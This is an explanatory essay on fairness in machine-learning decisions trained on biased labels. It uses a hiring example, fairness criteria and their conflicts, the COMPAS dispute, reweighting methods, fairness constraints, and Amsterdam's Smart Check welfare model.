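The worry about where the principle leads is partly justified, because giving the predictor group membership helps only when the label is sound. Zink and colleagues used diagnosed cancers as the label, and Kleinberg and colleagues used college grades. When the label is the panel's decision, including group membership does harm. With 500 places to fill, the predictor that included it selected nobody from group B, while even the predictor that left it out but included the postcode selected 50.

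### When blindness is enough

Hiding race or sex is therefore reasonable for an employer that has only prejudiced decisions to learn from, if the remaining features reveal almost nothing about an applicant's group and mean the same thing in each group. The employer must also be able to accept scores that are too low for everyone, which is easier with a ranking than with a fixed cutoff. Short application forms for a single kind of job may meet these conditions. Résumés, browsing histories and medical records rarely will, because they contain many details that differ between groups.

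The employer can test the first condition as Ceccon and colleagues did, by training a second predictor to predict the group from the other features. If its predictions are little better than chance, a blind predictor has almost no way to treat the groups differently. The test requires a record of each person's group, so an employer that intends to rely on blindness should keep that record but exclude it from the hiring predictor's inputs.

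## What the data cannot decide: choosing a fairness model

Leaving race or sex out of the data doesn't change the labels. An employer that suspects its hiring panel was prejudiced still has to decide which labels are wrong, and the hiring file doesn't contain that information.

### Two histories behind one table

Two explanations for the panel's 200 rejections of B applicants with the credential still fit the 2,000 rows equally well. Either everyone with the credential could do the job and prejudice kept out 200 able people, or the panel was fair and saw something the file doesn't record, such as bad writing in a job that requires clear writing.

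The employer has 500 places and fills them by lottery among applicants with the credential, taking 250 from each group. If the panel was prejudiced, all 500 people hired can do the job. If the panel was fair, all 250 hired from group A can do it, but only about 150 of the 250 from group B can, for a total of about 400.

| | Prejudiced panel | Fair panel |
|---|---|---|
| Able people hired, with 250 places for each group | 500 | 400 |
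| Able people hired, with all 500 places for group A | 500 | 500 |
| Able B applicants left out if group A gets every place | 500 | 300 |

Under either history, hiring only from group A is the safe choice for the employer because everyone it hires is able. But it also shuts out hundreds of able B applicants. If the employer knew the true history, it would know how much it would lose by splitting its hires equally between the groups. It would still have to decide whether giving able B applicants a chance is worth that loss.

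Further analysis of the file cannot reveal which history is true. Analysts compute every correlation, error rate and accuracy figure from the rows, and the rows are the same whichever history is true. More rows from the same panel would only give a more precise estimate of the 60% hiring rate. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) prove a general result of this kind in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They show that tests using only the predictions, the labels and the protected attribute cannot distinguish some situations that people would judge differently.

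*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes a related theorem about "what would have happened if" questions, such as whether the panel would have hired a particular applicant from group B had that person belonged to group A. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, and the theorem implies that observed data alone can almost never answer such questions.

### Evidence from outside the file

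Trial hires would give the most direct evidence. If the employer gave trials to 20 of the 200 rejected applicants, chosen at random, all 20 would succeed under one history and none under the other. The truth could also lie between the two, and if ten succeeded, the employer could conclude only that between 30% and 70% of the 200 were able. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that giving positive decisions to random applicants would often be the only way to check a deployed system's error rates. They also think it highly unlikely that banks would regularly lend to people who failed a risk assessment just to collect the data.

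An audit study is cheaper. Researchers send an employer pairs of made-up applications that match in everything except a sign of the applicant's group, such as a name, and count how often each version succeeds. A panel that prefers the A version is discriminating, though the study can't show which of the 200 real applicants it wronged. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data so that both groups had the same rate of "yes" labels. Standard measures then suggested parity, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

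The employer could also give applicants a writing test, which would help if it measured writing equally well in both groups. That assumption may be wrong, because researchers have found that verbal questions in the SAT, the American college admissions test, worked differently for African-American test-takers.

### What an employer wants to know and what it can record

The SAT example comes from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016), which explains such problems by separating three "spaces". The construct space holds the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use, such as an applicant's perseverance. The observed space holds what someone can record, such as a score on a questionnaire about perseverance. The decision space holds the results, such as "admit" or "reject". A predictor maps the observed space to the decision space, but people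 judge its fairness by comparing its decisions with the construct space, which nobody can see.

An assumption has to link the construct space to the observed space, and the researchers describe two, which they call worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the records are accurate in that people who are close together in the construct space are about equally close in the observed space. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities, whatever the records show. In the hiring example, ability to do the job belongs to the construct space and the panel's decision to the observed space. "What you see is what you get" corresponds to the fair panel, and "we're all equal" to the prejudiced one.

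"We're all equal" can mean that the groups really are equally able. It can also mean that the groups differ for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of their schools, and that the decision should treat them as if they were equal. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both because the mathematics is the same, but the practical results can differ. An employer who holds the second view may knowingly hire some people who can't yet do the job, and it would need to train them.

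The choice of fairness model also depends on the purpose of the decision. A college might want to admit the applicants with the highest achievement today or the most potential at birth, or it might want to reduce class differences. Each aim puts something different in the construct space. Grades could be an accurate record of today's achievement but a poor one of potential at birth.

Friedler and colleagues prove that each worldview supports a different method. If the records are accurate, treating people with similar records similarly is fair, and forcing equal results on the groups is unfair. If the groups are equal but the records make them look different, equalising the groups' results avoids discrimination, and treating people with similar records similarly causes it. A fairness model therefore combines a worldview, which is its assumption, with a criterion that fits it.

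### The main fairness criteria

Let *D* = 1 mean that the predictor selects a person, *Y* = 1 that the person's label is "yes", and *G* the person's group. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B)

Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates among people with a "yes" label:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B)

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people with a "no" label (*Y* = 0), so that false positives are also equally common. Calibration requires each group's scores to match how often its members have a "yes" label. Predictive parity, a similar criterion for yes-or-no decisions, requires the share of selected people with a "yes" label to be the same in each group.

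The table applies these criteria to two predictors for the hiring example. One copies every decision the panel made, and the other selects everyone with the credential.

| Measured against the panel's labels | Copy of the panel, A | Copy of the panel, B | Everyone with the credential, A | Everyone with the credential, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, out of all applicants | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
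| Selected, out of those the panel hired | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Selected, out of those the panel rejected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Hired by the panel, out of those selected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

A model that copies the panel's decisions fails demographic parity but satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Selecting everyone with the credential satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity but fails equalized odds and predictive parity. If the panel was prejudiced, however, those two failures appear only because the test treats its decisions as correct.

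Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. An employer can satisfy demographic parity by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' true outcome rates differ, and in their view such a predictor can hardly count as discriminatory. This second argument is persuasive when the label records who repaid a loan, but in the hiring file a "perfect" predictor would only reproduce the panel's decisions.

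### Which assumption supports which criterion

*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) matches the criteria with the worldviews. In the paper's terms, a predictor amplifies disparity if the gap between the groups' selection rates is larger than the gap in the construct space. A worldview supports a criterion if, under that worldview, no predictor that passes the criterion amplifies disparity and a predictor that is always right about the construct passes.

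The assumption that "we're all equal" supports demographic parity. If the groups don't differ in ability, any gap in selection rates is an amplification, and a predictor that measured ability perfectly would select the groups at equal rates.

"What you see is what you get" supports equalized odds. The reason is easiest to see for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a predictor selects a share *t* of people with a "yes" label and a share *f* of those with a "no" label, in both groups. If the groups' rates of "yes" labels are *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ, the gap in selection rates is

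(*t* − *f*)(*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)

Since *t* and *f* lie between 0 and 1, this can't be larger than the gap in the labels. In the hiring example the labels differ by 20 percentage points, so a predictor with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 in both groups would produce a gap of 16 points. If the labels are accurate, the true gap is also 20 points, and the predictor doesn't amplify it.

Equal opportunity requires less of the labels than equalized odds, because it ignores people labelled "no". It works even if many "no" labels are wrong, as long as the "yes" labels are right and the people who received them are typical of the able people in their group. This is why selecting everyone with the credential satisfies equal opportunity under either history.

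Neither worldview supports predictive parity. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a predictor can satisfy it while selecting almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other. Calibrated scores can also lead to a large gap between groups. When the employer ranked applicants by such scores to fill 500 places, the groups' selection rates differed by 50 percentage points, compared with 20 in the labels.

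Other researchers match the criteria differently. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, pairs calibration with the belief that group differences come from people's own choices, and equal false positive rates with a belief in structural bias. The first pairing is reasonable, since calibration accepts the recorded differences, though it doesn't limit how people use the scores. The second is harder to defend when the bias is in the labels, because counting false positives means accepting the "no" labels as correct.

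A wrong assumption does measurable harm. If the true gap between the groups is *d*, a predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be right about at most 1 − *d*/2 of people, averaged over the two groups. With a fair panel, *d* is 0.2 and the limit is 90%. Selecting everyone with the credential reaches that limit, because it is right about all of group A and 80% of group B. If instead the panel was prejudiced and the employer wrongly trusts its labels, the predictor that copies the panel satisfies equalized odds but creates a 20-point gap between equally able groups.

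### Criteria that preserve the recorded bias

Wachter and colleagues call a fairness criterion bias-preserving if a predictor that reproduced every label exactly would always satisfy it. Such a criterion can't be used to detect prejudice in the labels. Equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration are all bias-preserving. Of the 20 criteria in a 2018 review, they classify 13 as bias-preserving, two of them only when perfect prediction is possible without using the protected attribute.

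They call the remaining criteria bias-transforming. These include demographic parity, the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues, and conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary. All of these require someone to say which differences the predictor may keep. A developer using conditional demographic parity could pick a condition that hides an unwelcome gap, but critics can challenge the condition if the developer publishes it.

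The grading of A-levels in England in 2020 shows why the distinction matters. The pandemic had forced the cancellation of exams, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to predict the grades pupils would have earned. It fitted the grades to each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a school with weak results could receive a lower grade than she deserved. Pupils from ethnic minorities and poorer families lost out disproportionately. After a public outcry, teachers' predictions replaced the algorithm's grades. Wachter and colleagues point out that the algorithm had worked as designed, because its purpose was to match past results. Switching to teachers' predictions stopped a school's past results from limiting its strong pupils' grades, but did not address why some schools had done badly for years.

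They recommend bias-transforming criteria for decisions about people, partly because of their reading of European discrimination law, but they warn against enforcing demographic parity blindly. A bank that did so might lend to people who can't repay because discrimination has kept their wages low, and more people in the disadvantaged group could then go bankrupt.

### COMPAS and the conflict between criteria

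An engineer usually cannot avoid the choice by satisfying every fairness criterion at once. A dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, led researchers to prove this. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts the dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score was calibrated in both groups.

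Both sides could be right, because the groups had different base rates, or recorded rates of reoffending. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 500 people reoffend in one group and 300 in the other. A predictor flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Higher base rate | Lower base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 500 | 300 |
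| Flagged, and reoffended | 400 | 240 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 100 | 60 |
| Did not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 8.6% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. Engineers could equalise these false positives by flagging fewer people in that group, but then they would miss more of its reoffenders, or flags would no longer be equally reliable across the groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the general rule that two groups with equally reliable flags can have the same false positive and false negative rates only if their base rates are equal or the predictor is perfect.

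Demographic parity also conflicts with the other criteria. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that demographic parity and equalized odds are compatible only if base rates are equal or selection is random. For the hiring file, satisfying both would mean a lottery open to all 2,000 applicants, including those without the credential.

The theorems concern recorded labels. COMPAS is tested against recorded reoffending, which depends on whom the police catch, and Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that Black Americans are arrested more often than white Americans for the same crime. If the groups' true reoffending rates are closer than the recorded ones, part of the conflict comes from the records. In the hiring example, if the panel was prejudiced, the whole conflict disappears, because the credential then predicts ability perfectly and the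 groups' true base rates are equal.

Where the conflict is real, the purpose of the decision can help settle it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look. Equal false positive rates matter more for detention, where a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. Calibration matters for a risk score that a doctor must interpret.

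### Is declining to choose also a choice?

Friedler and colleagues argue that choosing a method requires explicitly choosing a worldview. Wachter and colleagues add that treating existing inequality as the baseline is not neutral. An engineer could reply that nobody made such a choice, because the employer asked for a forecast of the panel's decisions and got one.

That reply is correct about the forecast alone. Someone can predict what a panel will do without thinking the panel is right, and an auditor might use the forecast to investigate the panel's prejudice. But once the employer uses the forecast to fill posts, the 200 rejections count against the next B applicants, which makes sense only if the panel had good reasons for those rejections. The new applicants get the same result as they would from an engineer who openly trusted the labels.

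The claim is therefore true of the effects of a predictor in use. It doesn't show that the engineer believes the labels. It also doesn't show that trusting them is wrong, because trusting them is correct when the panel is fair.

The employer could also decline to choose a fairness model without committing anyone to a worldview. It could postpone the project and run trials first. Binns notes that decision-makers faced with assumptions that go beyond the data may conclude that they should reject machine learning for the task. But someone has to fill the posts in the meantime, and if the old panel does so, any prejudice continues.

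### More than two worldviews

Yeom and Tschantz concede that neither worldview is likely to hold in practice. They propose a range between the two, set by a number *α*, which is the share of the recorded gap that is real. It runs from 0, where the groups are equal, to 1, where the whole gap is real. If the employer believes that half of the 200 rejected applicants were able, *α* is 0.5, the true gap is 10 points, and the predictor's selection rates may differ by up to 10 points.

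A moderate error in *α* also reduces accuracy less than choosing the wrong extreme. If the true value is 0.5 and the employer enforces demographic parity, which assumes 0, accuracy can reach at most 95% instead of 90%. Yeom and Tschantz want social research and public dialogue to determine the value of *α*.

This answers most of the objection that two worldviews are too few, but Binns mentions two possibilities that do not fit on a scale from "no real gap" to "the recorded gap". An advantaged group may deserve an even larger share of positive decisions than it receives, or a disadvantaged group may be more able than everyone else. The number also measures only the size of a gap. If the panel had hired 150 able and 150 unable B applicants and rejected another 150 able ones, the recorded gap would be the right size even though 300 labels were wrong.

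### Assumptions that nobody can check

A critic may object that an engineer who assumes equality in a space nobody can observe is presenting a political belief as mathematics. Researchers who build on Friedler's framework acknowledge the difficulty. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) presents a method for balancing several criteria, but concedes that the method can't undo biased measurement and that the available data usually can't fully settle whether the labels match the construct space. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) discusses a philosophical account in which people must stipulate, for each task, when two individuals count as equal.

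The objection applies equally to anyone who trusts the labels, because that also requires an assumption about the construct space. Trials, audit studies and independent tests can make one assumption more plausible than another, even if they can't prove it. If an employer writes down that half of the 20-point gap comes from its panel's prejudice, a trial of rejected applicants could refute that claim. The other reading of "we're all equal" is that the employer should treat the groups as if they were equal. That reading needs a moral argument, and evidence of this kind has no bearing on it.

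### Real differences that injustice caused

In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) object that even a correct record can be a bad basis for a decision. They attribute the higher recorded reoffending rate among Black Americans to a long history of discrimination, including segregation, police brutality and underfunded public services. Using even a perfectly calibrated score would then punish people for the conditions they had to live in. On this view, knowing whether the recorded gap is real is not enough to decide what to do about it.

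Binns gives an example in which both questions arise. A bank's records show that women have repaid loans less often than men. One reason is that clerks were more lenient with men who paid late, so the records are wrong about who was reliable. Another is that women were more likely to be single parents with unpredictable expenses, which really can make repayment harder. Correcting for the clerks' leniency makes the forecasts more accurate, but correcting for the effects of single parenthood may make them less accurate. The case for the second correction is that women shouldn't be disadvantaged by unequal caring duties.

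Friedler and colleagues can accommodate this through the "as if equal" reading. They draw on the economist John Roemer, who holds that disadvantages of birth or chance should not count against people, but that their own choices and effort may. The disagreement is about when in a person's life society should correct for those disadvantages. A college might decide that admission is the right time, while a hospital hiring surgeons would probably say it was too late.

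This reply shows that a fairness model can express the objection, but whoever chooses the model must still make the difficult judgement. That judgement depends largely on how a generous decision affects the person who receives it. A place on a training course can help someone overcome an unjust disadvantage, while a loan they can't repay adds to it. Two separate statements, one about how much of the gap is real and one about how much of the real gap should count, describe the model more usefully than the label "We're all equal".

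### What the criteria leave out

Green and Hu's broader complaint is that comparing groups ignores most of what makes a decision just. COMPAS misclassified many defendants of both races, a fault that comparisons between the races leave out. The score may also lead judges to give more weight to preventing the offender from committing more crimes, without anyone having debated the change, because this is the only aim of sentencing that comes with a number. Sentences are also supposed to deter other people, rehabilitate the offender and deliver just punishment.

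The criteria also have flaws of their own. An employer that hires nobody satisfies demographic parity. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes the "levelling down" objection, that enforcing equality can make results worse for every group. Ferrara notes that the standard measures assess results and not the reasons for them. A predictor that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another can produce equal results overall, though individuals still face different rules. Smola and Smola prove that this weakness is general. Whenever the data for two groups differ, a predictor can satisfy any finite set of such criteria and still violate another.

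The best reply is to expect less from a criterion. Yeom and Tschantz treat their tests as diagnostics that can reveal a problem with a predictor but can't show that it is fair. They treat a failed test as a reason to investigate. The cause might be a faulty learning procedure, labels that don't match the construct, or missing features. An engineer who uses a criterion this way can still ask questions about the institution. If the hiring predictor selects 30% of group B and 50% of group A, the employer might investigate and find that the cause is how the panel read applications, which no change to the program would fix.

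Green and Hu read the impossibility results as showing that there are "no easy answers", but they reject the idea that the results make all choices equally legitimate. They propose making the design and adoption of such predictors a matter for democratic deliberation as well as technical analysis. That is compatible with choosing a fairness model, since people can deliberate about an assumption only after someone has stated it.

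## How engineers compensate for biased data, and what happens when they do

An employer that has chosen a fairness model can apply it in four ways. It can find a better label, as the makers of the health-care predictor did. It can reweight the data so that some past cases count more than others. It can restrict training to rules that meet a fairness criterion. Or it can keep the predictor and set a different threshold for each group.

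A better label removes the error at its source, so engineers should look for one first. The other three methods keep the panel's decisions as labels, and their success depends on what the engineers assume about the panel.

### Separate thresholds

If prejudice explains all 200 rejections of B applicants with the credential, every score in group B is 0.6 times what it should be. An employer that wants only people with at least an 80% chance of being able to do the job can keep a threshold of 0.8 for group A and use 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for group B. Everyone with the credential then passes. But if the panel was fair, the lower threshold lets in 200 people who can't do the job.

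Separate thresholds also leave the order within each group unchanged. If a panel rewarded some achievement in A applicants but ignored it in B applicants, a predictor trained on the panel's decisions would rank the B applicants in the wrong order, and no threshold would fix that. Jiang and Nachum (2019) make the related point in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* that adding fairness only after training may not give the best balance between fairness and accuracy.

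### Reweighing past cases

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed a method called reweighing, which keeps every label but makes some rows count more than others. It compares the file with an imaginary one in which group and hiring have nothing to do with each other. Each row gets the weight

P(*G*) × P(*Y*) / P(*G*, *Y*)

where *G* is the person's group and *Y* the label. Half of the applicants in the hiring example belong to group A, and the panel hired 40% of all applicants. If group had made no difference, hired A applicants would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the file. They actually make up 25%, so each of them counts as 20/25 = 0.8 of a row.

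| | Share if group made no difference | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, group A | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Rejected, group A | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Hired, group B | 20% | 15% | 1.33 |
| Rejected, group B | 30% | 35% | 0.86 |

In the weighted file, the panel hired 40% of each group. But the score of B applicants with the credential rises only from 0.6 to

(300 × 1.33) / (300 × 1.33 + 200 × 0.86) = 0.70

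Group A applicants with the credential still score 1.0, because the panel rejected none of them. An employer that fills 500 places from the top of the ranking will still hire nobody from group B. Reweighing would help only if the employer's threshold were between 0.6 and 0.7.

The method falls short because it equalizes the groups' overall hiring rates but ignores how the panel treated people with the same qualifications. In the weighted data, 40% of group A hold the credential and the panel hired all of them, while 57% of group B hold it and the panel hired 70% of them, so the hiring rate is 40% in both groups. The weights equalize the rates partly by making group B look better qualified, and much of the unequal treatment remains.

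The engineers could instead balance the hiring rates only among people with the credential. The 300 hired B applicants would again get a weight of 1.33, but the 200 rejected ones would get 0.5, and group B's score would rise to 0.8. That would still be below group A's score, because no A applicant with the credential was rejected and reweighting can't add rejections. To make the scores equal, the engineers would have to give the 200 rejections a weight of zero, which amounts to deciding that the panel was wrong to reject any of those applicants.

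Deleting the group column as well doesn't help if the postcode stays in the file. Reweighing then raises the score for the South of the city from 0.64 to 0.72, but the North stays at 0.96 and still gets all 500 places.

### Weights from a model of the biased labeller

Jiang and Nachum derive their weights from an assumption about how biased labels arise. They assume that each person has a true chance of deserving a "yes", and that these chances satisfy some fairness criterion, such as demographic parity. They also assume that the labeller wants to be accurate but has a certain amount of bias, so the labels are as close to the truth as that bias allows. They define closeness using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

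It follows that the labeller's chance of giving label *y* to a person with features *x* is proportional to

true chance × exp(−*λc*(*x*, *y*))

Here *λ* is the strength of the bias, and *c* depends on the criterion. For demographic parity with two groups of equal size, *c* is 1 for a "yes" in group B, −1 for a "yes" in group A and 0 for any "no". The labeller therefore divides the odds of a "yes" by the same factor for everyone in group B and multiplies them by that factor for everyone in group A. To reverse this, engineers give each row the weight

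*w*(*x*, *y*) = exp(*λc*(*x*, *y*)) / (1 + exp(*λc*(*x*, 1)))

For example, if each group has 90 people, all with a true chance of 0.8, the true odds are 4 to 1. With a factor of 2, the odds become 2 to 1 in group B, giving 60 "yes" labels and 30 "no" labels, and 8 to 1 in group A, giving 80 and 10. The formula gives "yes" rows a weight of 2/3 in group B and 1/3 in group A, and "no" rows a weight of 1/3 in group B and 2/3 in group A. The weighted totals are then 40 to 10 in group B and about 26.7 to 6.7 in group A, which restores the true odds of 4 to 1 in both.

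Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted rows is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people count more than others. In the example, the B applicants have a total weight of 50 and the A applicants about 33.

Since nobody knows *λ* in practice, the procedure starts with a guess, trains a predictor and checks whether it satisfies the fairness criterion. If it doesn't, the procedure adjusts *λ*, recalculates the weights and trains again. The size of the correction depends on the engineers' assumption that the true labels satisfy that criterion. If the groups really differ, the procedure will treat accurate labels as biased.

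The model also can't describe a hiring panel that rejects B applicants it knows are able, only one that leans against them in doubtful cases. Multiplying or dividing odds never turns a certain "yes" into a 60% chance, so if all 500 B applicants with the credential were certain to do the job well, a labeller of this kind would have hired all of them.

### When a fairness constraint finds the right answer

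Engineers can also build fairness into training by looking for the rule with the smallest error among those that meet a fairness criterion. They usually do this by adding a penalty to the error when a rule violates the criterion. Jiang and Nachum warn that this can make training more complicated and less stable, but Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that it can also undo the bias in the labels.

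Suppose the panel had hired only 200 of the 500 B applicants with the credential, although all of them were able. Rejecting all of group B would contradict the panel in 200 cases, while selecting everyone with the credential would contradict it in 300, so a predictor that only minimises error will reject all of group B. If engineers also require equal opportunity, measured among the people the panel hired, the predictor can reject all of group B only by rejecting all of group A too, which would contradict the panel in 700 cases. The rule with the least error is then to select everyone with the credential, which is the correct rule.

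The theorem covers a more general case. Let *r* be group B's share of the population, and let *η* be how often even the best possible predictor is wrong. The file keeps each truly positive case in group B with probability *β*₊ and each truly negative case with probability *β*₋. The labeller then changes each remaining positive label to negative with probability *ν*. Training under an equal-opportunity constraint recovers the best true predictor if

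(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)*β*₊(1 − 2*ν*) − *ηβ*₋] > 0

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)*β*₋ − *ηβ*₊(1 − 2*ν*)] > 0

The first condition ensures that the best predictor outperforms one that rejects everyone, and the second ensures that it outperforms one that selects everyone. If group B is at most a third of the population and *η* is below a quarter, both conditions hold however strong the bias is, as long as some positive cases keep their labels.

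The proof needs several more assumptions. The best predictor must select the same share of each group and be wrong equally often in both, with its errors spread evenly. Group A's data must be sound. The bias must affect B's positive cases at random, regardless of their other features, so that those left in the data are representative. The predictor must be able to treat the groups differently, and the data must be unlimited. Mohit Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to other data distributions and kinds of predictor, provided the best predictor is fair and robust.

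The assumption about randomness may well be false for real panels. If the panel had accepted only B applicants who went to the same schools as its members, the 200 it hired would not be typical of the able people in group B. A predictor could then satisfy equal opportunity by favouring B applicants from those schools.

Other criteria recover less. In the original hiring example, selecting everyone with the credential fails equalized odds. The lowest-error rule that satisfies equalized odds hires everyone with the credential and about 143 group A applicants without it, so that group A's false positive rate matches group B's rate of 29%.

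Blum and Stangl consider demographic parity inadequate too. Suppose half of each group is able, but half of the able people in group B are missing from the data. Able people then make up half of group A's rows but only a third of group B's, so a predictor that selects equal shares of both groups must make mistakes in at least one. Their judgment seems too harsh when the only fault is wrong labels. In the hiring example, selecting everyone with the credential satisfies demographic parity.

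In one model of biased data, reweighting works when cases are missing or when labels are wrong, but it can fail when both happen. Suppose group B has 400 people, 100 of them able. The file includes all the able people but only 100 of the other 300, and the labeller then marks half of the able people "no". The file now has 50 "yes" labels among 200 people, or 25%, which matches the true rate. If group A's rate is also 25%, engineers who compare the two groups will find nothing to fix, although half of group B's able people have the wrong label.

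Jørgensen and colleagues cite Blum and Stangl's paper as showing that demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration fail when labels are biased. This summary can mislead because Blum and Stangl did not test calibration as a remedy, and their main result is that equal opportunity succeeds.

### What compensation costs in accuracy

In the version of the example where the panel hired only 200 B applicants, making the model fairer can lower its measured accuracy, as people often say it does, or raise it. The direction and size of the change depend on which labels the engineers use to measure accuracy.

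| | Accuracy against the panel's labels | Accuracy if everyone with the credential is able |
|---|---|---|
| Without a constraint (group B rejected) | 90% | 75% |
| With equal opportunity (everyone with the credential selected) | 85% | 100% |

The constraint lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points when accuracy is measured against the panel's labels. That loss is real if the panel was fair, since its labels are then correct, but if the panel was prejudiced, the constraint actually raises accuracy by 25 points.

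An ordinary test therefore can't show that compensation makes a predictor worse. Blum and Stangl's theorem doesn't show that compensation improves accuracy in general either, because they assume that equal shares of both groups truly deserve a "yes". They suggest this is realistic for some alleged crimes, where groups behave the same way despite different arrest rates, but acknowledge that it won't be realistic everywhere.

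### Equality in the file but not among applicants

A predictor can meet a fairness criterion on the recorded cases and fail it on the people who apply. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay a loan. Prejudiced loan officers approved 80 of them in group A, but only the 40 with the strongest records in group B. Engineers train a predictor on these borrowers, and it approves 75% of those who repaid in each group, which is 60 people in group A and 30 in group B. The people the officers turned away have weaker records, and the predictor approves only a quarter of them, 5 of 20 in group A and 15 of 60 in group B. In total, it approves 65 of the 100 people who would repay in group A and 45 of the 100 in group B.

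Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou call this "residual unfairness". The bank's own tests would show perfect equality, because they cover only its borrowers.

### Levelling down

Engineers can also make results equal by worsening them for one group without helping anyone else. Suppose a screening program finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Engineers could equalise these rates by making the program miss more cancers in the first group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups considerably worse off.

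An equal-opportunity constraint can produce a predictor that selects nobody when Blum and Stangl's first condition fails. Suppose group B makes up 1,200 of the 2,000 applicants, half of each group hold the credential, and the panel hired all 400 credentialed applicants in group A but only 60 of the 600 in group B. Selecting everyone with the credential would contradict the panel's decisions 540 times, while rejecting everyone would contradict them 460 times. The constrained predictor with the smallest error therefore selects nobody.

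When the number of places is fixed, a place that one group loses usually goes to another, so the objection applies mainly to decisions without such a limit, like diagnosis. In those decisions, engineers can set a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equal results, and work on improving the data for the group that the predictor works badly for.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. That year the Dutch public learned that the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of child-benefit fraud in a crackdown that used an algorithm. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper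 Trouw, the city hoped to show that it could do better. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and wanted to investigate fewer people, since more than half of its investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes.

The city trained the predictor on 3,400 past investigations, with "investigation worthy" as the label. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city admitted this label was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The predictor used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's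 *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check, an employee checked each flagged application before any full investigation, and another employee made the final decision.

The city then had to choose a fairness criterion. Lighthouse Reports calculated several for the original predictor.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
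| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because needless investigations harm people, and it wanted every group to bear an equal share of that harm.

In 2022 the city tested the predictor on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and experts rechecked the results. The predictor wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

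The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before introducing a predictor. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often, so the predictor had not simply reproduced their bias. Bias reversal could explain the difference if caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, but nobody has tested this.

The engineers reweighted the training data to correct the predictor. Among the cases labelled "investigation worthy", they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among the other cases. The share of people wrongly flagged became almost equal for the two nationality groups. But the gap between these groups in how often a flag was wrong grew, and so did an existing gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.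 The engineers had tried to correct only for nationality.

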